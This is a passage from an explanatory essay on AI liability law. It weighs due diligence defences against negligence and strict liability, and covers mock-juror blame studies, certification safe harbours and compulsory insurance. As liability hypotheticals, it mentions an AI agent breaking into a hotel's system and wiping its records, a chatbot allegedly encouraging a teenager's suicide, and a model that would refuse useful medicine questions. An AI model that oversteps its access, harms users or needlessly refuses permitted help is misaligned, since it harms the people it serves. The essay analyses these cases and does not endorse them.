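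From January 2027 developers must also tell deployers about a system's known limitations, explain how to monitor it, and notify them of important updates. This information would help a deployer decide whether it could reasonably rely on its supplier. Complying with these duties is not a defence to a claim under other laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the start date.

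American proposals differ in how they treat downstream companies. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophes exempts them. Under the AI LEAD Act, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, a deployer could be liable if it substantially modified or intentionally misused a system.

### How mock jurors divide the blame

In many American lawsuits a jury decides each party's percentage of fault, so the division between companies, users and victims depends partly on how ordinary people think about AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 199 Americans recruited online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They first told participants that fault meant carelessness that contributed to a foreseeable harm.

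Each participant judged two of four invented accidents, in which a victim had lost $100,000. The accidents involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business records. The participants divided the fault three times:

- In the first round they could blame the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that had built and deployed it, or the AI system itself.
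- In the second round they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and divided the blame among the other three.
- In the third round they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, with a calculator on the screen, and divided the blame again.

In the first round, 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one accident. When they could no longer do so, some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim, the user or both, rather than to the company, in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI.

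Part of this movement was arithmetic, because a participant who scaled up everyone's share in proportion would give the victim and user a little more. After allowing for that, blame still shifted towards the victim or user in 26 of 95 verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage".

Three participants' answers show how much the differences could cost. In the first round, each put 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript on the author, 40% on the AI company, 35% on the editor who had uploaded it, and 15% on the AI. In the second round, they gave different answers. The last two columns of the table assume that the editor has no money.

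| Fault in the second round: author / company / editor | Author's compensation if the company pays only its own share | Author's compensation if the company must also cover the editor's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12% / 47% / 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

In the third round, some participants learned about rules under which a small change in the percentages of fault can greatly change the compensation, such as one that gives nothing to a victim with at least half the fault. Few changed their verdicts in response. Ten of 258 verdicts crossed their rule's threshold, against 3 of 131 in a comparison group that learned about rules without such thresholds. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own, and together they raised the share of verdicts on the side of the threshold that favoured the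 victim by 3.9 percentage points. One participant cut the victim's share of fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore the compensation, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

The weight-loss accident is closest to the pharmacy example. The victim, who had a kidney condition, ignored the AI's warning to see a doctor, and participants gave him 64% of the blame on average. But the AI's diet plan was safe, and a friend's advice to fast caused the injury. The result is therefore weak evidence of how jurors would treat a patient who followed a wrong dose from a pharmacy chain's adviser, even if the adviser carried a standing warning to "ask your pharmacist".

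The study also does not show how jurors would divide fault between a developer, a fine-tuner and a deployer, because one company played all three roles. Nguyen and colleagues think contracts will mostly settle that question, since the companies can negotiate over who bears the risk. This is more plausible for Microsoft and OpenAI, their example, than for a single pharmacy buying from a large supplier. Real jurors also discuss a case together before deciding. In England, judges decide almost all civil claims without a jury.

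Nguyen and colleagues propose that anyone who contributes to a harm by deploying or using generative AI without reasonable care should be liable for the victim's full compensation. This would protect the author in the table when the editor cannot pay, but not when jurors shift the blame to the author. It also would not help the methotrexate patient if the developer, the software firm and the pharmacy chain had all taken reasonable care, because the proposal applies only to careless parties.

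## Would a due diligence defence make AI companies more careful or less?

Whether a due diligence defence would make AI companies more careful depends mainly on which rule it replaces. People harmed by AI in Britain and the United States often have to prove negligence, and making companies prove they took care would probably make them more careful. If AI companies were already strictly liable, adding the defence would probably make the richest of them less careful about everyday harm. The food-law version carries much less of that risk because it excuses a company from penalties but not from compensation. These are predictions, because the food evidence does not isolate the effect of the defence and courts have decided very few AI cases.

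### Negligence, with a stricter rule for malfunctions

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because much of the benefit of a general-purpose model goes to people who never pay for it. A company that pays for all the harm its model causes, but earns only a small share of the benefit, may withhold useful features.

Suppose people ask a free chatbot about their medicines. Each answer is worth $3 to the person asking and earns the company 2 cents. Even if the company takes every reasonable precaution, one answer in a million causes an injury that costs the patient $1m, so the average harm is $1 per answer. Under strict liability the company loses 98 cents on each answer, so it trains the model to refuse such questions, although answering them does more good than harm. With a due diligence defence against patients' claims, it would keep answering, and the injured patients would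 bear the loss.

This argument is weaker when customers pay. The curry factory can add 5p to the price of each meal, and a pharmacy chain could pay $1 more per answer if the answers were worth it. Some defenders of strict liability also want governments to subsidise useful AI. Ramakrishnan replies that a general grant would not change a company's decision about a particular risky answer. This fits the example, where a subsidy would change the decision only if it exceeded 98 cents per answer. But the argument relies on hypothetical cases, and it is hard to know how often companies would hold back.

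Ramakrishnan accepts that victims should not always have to prove carelessness, and proposes a malfunction rule. A model malfunctions if it does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, or if it clearly falls short of the safety people expect. In the milder version, a jury may infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. In the stronger version, the company must prove it took reasonable care. The stronger version is very close to a due diligence defence against compensation claims, but it applies only to malfunctions.

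The stronger version would shift the burden of proof in lawsuits such as the one over Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. His family alleges that a chatbot encouraged him and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and taken reasonable steps. Under ordinary negligence the family has to prove its allegation about the testing, but the stronger rule would require OpenAI to prove that it took those steps. The rule would also help victims who cannot find an expert witness. Ramakrishnan notes that many independent experts used to work for the large developers, may still hold shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

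Judges would have to decide what counts as a malfunction. An AI adviser that tells a patient to take methotrexate every day has plainly malfunctioned. One that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis probably has not, so the patient would still have to prove carelessness.

The hotel whose records an AI agent wiped could use the rule, because breaking into a computer system is a crime. But the developer in that example had tested its agent thoroughly, and if the developer could prove this, the hotel would get nothing from it.

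### Strict liability

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, would make the developer pay the hotel. Under Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, the hotel would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a civil wrong if a person had done it. It would also have to prove that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable however carefully it had tested the model.

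Weil thinks courts ask too narrow a question about care. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done less damage. Weil expects courts likewise to ask whether AI developers used well-established safety methods, but not whether anyone should have built such a system yet. A due diligence defence would probably have the same weakness.

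Ramakrishnan thinks courts can treat releasing a model as careless in itself, and found no lawsuit in which an AI developer had pleaded that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. This is only weak reassurance, because the first large group of lawsuits over such behaviour is recent.

Weil also argues that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Lawmakers do not have to settle the question first, because a company pays in proportion to the harm its systems turn out to cause. This holds for everyday harm but not for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

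An example adapted from Ramakrishnan's shows why. A developer worth $900bn can release a model cautiously or boldly. Either way there is a 1% chance of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion after the cautious release and $5 trillion after the bold one. Under strict liability the developer's expected loss is $9bn in both cases, because it can lose only what it has, so it picks whichever release earns more. Under negligence, caution improves its chance of winning in court. If that chance rose from 10% to 30%, caution would cut its expected loss by $1.8bn. The developer would still choose the bold release for an extra $2bn of profit, even though that release adds $40bn of expected harm.

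Weil also supports punitive damages for advanced AI, in a forthcoming article that Ramakrishnan cites. Punitive damages could close this gap if courts added them to smaller cases. Suppose the model causes about 100 minor accidents, each of which had a one in 10,000 chance of being the disaster. If the disaster happened, the developer would be unable to pay $100bn of the damages after the cautious release, or $4.1 trillion after the bold one. If courts added one ten-thousandth of that unpaid amount to the damages in each minor case, the developer would pay an extra $10m per accident after the cautious release and $410m after the bold one. Over 100 accidents the difference is $40bn, which equals the extra harm.

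This approach is weak because a court would have to estimate the one in 10,000 figure. A tenfold error in either direction would change the damages tenfold, and courts have no disasters of this kind to learn from. A company whose model caused no minor accidents before its disaster would never pay the extra damages.

The Future of Life Institute would apply strict liability only to catastrophes. It supports strict liability there because some risk remains even after reasonable care, and because victims cannot prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence. A due diligence defence would help with the evidence problem, since the company would have to produce its records. But it would leave the remaining risk uncovered, because a careful developer could cause a catastrophe and owe nothing.

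The institute's rule for open-weight models is harder to defend. A developer that released its model's parameters would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from versions that others had altered. Ramakrishnan points out that an open model with hacking skills might help people defend their computers more than it helped attackers, and strict liability ignores that benefit. But the developer cannot recall the model once people have downloaded it, so the decision to release deserves unusual caution.

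### Safe harbours tied to outside standards

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the most detailed case for a safe harbour. Under its proposal, a government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that chose to join and passed its audit would be immune from compensation claims when other people misused its models. It would lose the immunity if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

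The immunity would stop the hotel from suing a certified developer if a thief used the developer's AI agent to break into the hotel's system. The hotel could still sue if the agent broke in without anyone asking it to.

Ball compares AI to telephones and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and no one sues a power company because a criminal used its electricity. He also thinks lawsuits are a poor way to write safety standards, since untrained juries would write the first ones from whichever cases happened to reach them. Lawsuits are expensive too, and by most estimates only about half of the money awarded reaches the victims, against about 85% in the American scheme for vaccine injuries.

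The comparison with telephones is imperfect because an AI developer has much more control than a telephone company. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and watch for people who keep making them, and Ball himself lists such monitoring among the tasks a governance system should encourage. Once victims can no longer sue over misuse, a developer's reason to do this work comes mainly from the auditor.

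Ball's proposal therefore gives private auditors a reason to be strict. If an auditor overlooked bad practice, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its immunity, so careful developers would avoid lax auditors. But if one auditor had certified five large developers and one of them caused a disaster, revoking the auditor's licence would expose the other four to lawsuits too. The commission might therefore hesitate, however lax the auditor had been.

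Fathom, which sponsored California's version, SB 813, also had an interest in the outcome. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the group hoped to become a certifier. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper.

A safe harbour also works only if developers fear the lawsuits it blocks, and those lawsuits already give them a reason to be careful. An essay in The Dispatch makes this point and adds that fixing liability law would undermine private governance. American courts have often refused to hold sellers responsible for what their customers do. Car dealers, for instance, have no duty to check that a buyer holds a driving licence. If courts treated AI developers the same way, the public would give up little by granting the immunity, but few developers would accept yearly audits to get it.

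*Putting Private Governance into Action*, a post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls the scheme "all upside" for developers, because they can leave at any time and lose only the shield. The public's gain is less certain. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, warns in a comment on an AI policy report that safe harbours are risky while nobody knows how large the dangers are or which precautions work (LawAI). A due diligence defence is better suited to that uncertainty, because a court can reject a precaution that everyone thought was enough.

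### Which companies, and which harms?

The table gives the likely effect of a demanding due diligence defence that covered compensation claims as well as penalties.

| Company and harm | Compared with strict liability | Compared with negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer, everyday harm | Less careful about what courts cannot check, and readier to release | More careful |
| Large developer, catastrophe | Slightly more careful | Slightly more careful |
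| Small fine-tuner | More careful, if it can afford the required tests | More careful |
| Deployer | Less careful if it is rich enough to pay its victims | More careful, if it has to test the system its customers use |

A large developer can pay for ordinary accidents, so strict liability gives it a reason to do even the safety work that no court would notice. For everyday harm, compensating every victim while allowing a due diligence defence against penalties, as food law does, looks best. Free services may be an exception if this approach would make them stop answering useful questions.

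No liability rule does enough about catastrophes. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer which has already caused more damage than it can pay for may gamble on an even riskier product, hoping to earn enough to survive. This is one reason Ramakrishnan wants regulation that applies before release. An article in Lawfare also argues that tort law should be secondary, and that regulation is the better choice if only one is possible. A due diligence defence could still apply to penalties for breaking such regulations, as it does in food law.

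Small fine-tuners often have too little money for the threat of compensation to deter them, so a defence they can realistically earn gives them a better reason to test. The Rhode Island bill instead makes the developer pay if the fine-tuner could not have foreseen the harm. Ramakrishnan worries about developers paying for other people's mistakes, and gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases. The bill would not usually make the developer pay in that case, because a careful university could have foreseen the wrong diagnoses. But judges would have to ask what a fine-tuner would have foreseen if it had tested properly. Otherwise a fine-tuner could pass its liability to the developer by not testing.

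The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts deployers from its liability for catastrophes. This protects small businesses from ruin, but it gives a hospital no extra reason to switch off a system that is behaving strangely, although other laws would still apply to the hospital. For everyday harm, the defence should require deployers to test the live system, since they may be the only ones who see it in use.

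### Who proves care, and by what standard?

Placing the burden of proof on the company helps victims who cannot obtain the evidence, but it disadvantages careful companies with poor records. It may also encourage all companies to keep records mainly for legal defence.

A certificate could move the burden of proof back to the victim. BillTrack50 describes a version of SB 813 under which the court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. According to Citizen Portal, a draft Ohio bill includes a similar presumption. In a negligence claim, such a presumption changes little unless it is hard to rebut, because the victim already has to prove carelessness. A reader of Hyperdimensional also pointed out that companies can already offer compliance with industry standards as evidence of care.

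The presumption would matter far more if the law first reversed the burden of proof for everyone. In the earlier example of a hundred cases, a company without a certificate would pay in eighty and a certified one in twenty. That difference would give companies a strong incentive to get a certificate and to look for one that is easy to obtain.

The standard can come from courts, certifiers or competitors. A court can respond to new dangers, but only slowly and after someone has been harmed. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, defends general legal duties of this kind, arguing that rules written for one technology go out of date and tend to favour the large companies that help to write them. He wants fewer new laws, which would leave victims with the burden of proof. The open wording of the food defence avoids the problem of outdated rules without leaving victims with that burden.

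Certifiers can update a standard every few months, but they may compete for customers by being lenient. American states have begun to try certification. In California, a revised SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). It directs the state to designate outside organisations to assess AI systems, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot (Fathom), while Virginia has only ordered a study.

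Ramakrishnan suggests that lawmakers could also use competitors as the benchmark. A developer that caused a catastrophe would face penalties or extra damages if it had left out a safety measure that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. Its directors could be personally liable too. The standard would then rise whenever one company improved, without officials having to write it down. But the rule would not cover precautions that every developer had omitted, and developers might be slower to adopt an expensive new measure if they all preferred that nobody did.

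### When should a company lose the defence?

In food law, a late report does not by itself defeat the defence. Lawmakers could choose a stricter rule for AI, which would discourage delays like the one over the Australian Medicare portal. But a company that had missed a strict deadline could then be better off hiding the breach. Suppose the full penalty is $10m and the authorities would discover a hidden breach 30% of the time. A company that has missed the deadline, and so lost its defence, expects to pay $3m if it keeps quiet and $10m if it reports, so it will keep quiet. If late reporters paid a reduced penalty of $2m, it would report.

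A rule that denied the defence to companies without records would matter most where the victim bears the burden of proof, because a company there can benefit from not keeping any. Under the food defence, the company must prove its own diligence, so one without records would usually lose anyway. Keeping records also creates a privacy risk, since logs of what patients ask a medication adviser are sensitive and a small firm might not be able to protect them properly. Lawmakers could require every company to keep logs of tests and software changes, but require logs of conversations to be kept only for a limited time.

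The law could also remove the defence when the harm is large enough, so that victims of the worst accidents would not have to argue about care. But developers are least able to pay for accidents of that size, so the rule would take away the reward for caution where strict liability works worst. Strict liability does discourage some releases altogether. The $900bn developer would need to earn more than $9bn from a release to make it worthwhile, compared with $6.3bn if it had a 30% chance of proving its care.

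A reply on Hyperdimensional suggests a softer threshold for Ball's scheme. Above a certain size of harm, the safe harbour would become a rebuttable presumption that the developer had met the standard of care. Victims could then win by proving that the developer was careless, and developers would still benefit from being careful.

### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance directly addresses the problem of companies that cannot pay compensation. It would also weaken the case for extending the due diligence defence to compensation claims, because the defence's main advantage over strict liability is its effect on how careful those companies are.

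Insurance should work best for everyday harm. Tran (2026) reports in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that major insurers are already piloting policies for losses caused by chatbot errors. These errors are frequent and fairly small, so insurers can learn what they cost and charge careless companies more. Tran adds that insurance can pay victims without first settling which company in a long chain was at fault. The methotrexate patient could then claim quickly, and the insurers could argue afterwards about whether the developer, the software firm or the pharmacy chain should pay.

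Insurers would decide which small firms could stay in business. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about American liability law left vaccine makers, day-care centres and even town governments unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to buy it at all. A law requiring cover that nobody sold would in effect ban the product.

Catastrophes need far more cover than lawmakers might expect. Ramakrishnan's example of a developer worth $5bn, whose system might cause $200bn of damage, gives an idea of the amount. The most thorough safety measures cost $150m more than the next best and cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.1%. Under strict liability they are worth buying only if the developer and its insurer together stand to lose at least

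$150m ÷ 0.004 = $37.5bn

The law would therefore have to require about $32.5bn of insurance, from an insurer able to check the measures and price them correctly. With only $1bn of cover, the developer would choose the basic measures.

Private insurers may not offer that much cover for a risk with no history of claims. Tran notes that in nuclear power, governments often have to cover losses above the private insurance limit. Tran also questions whether taxpayers should underwrite the risks of private AI companies, which may not provide a public good as vaccines do. If a government insured these companies, it would need to charge riskier developers more, or its cover would give them no reason to be safer.
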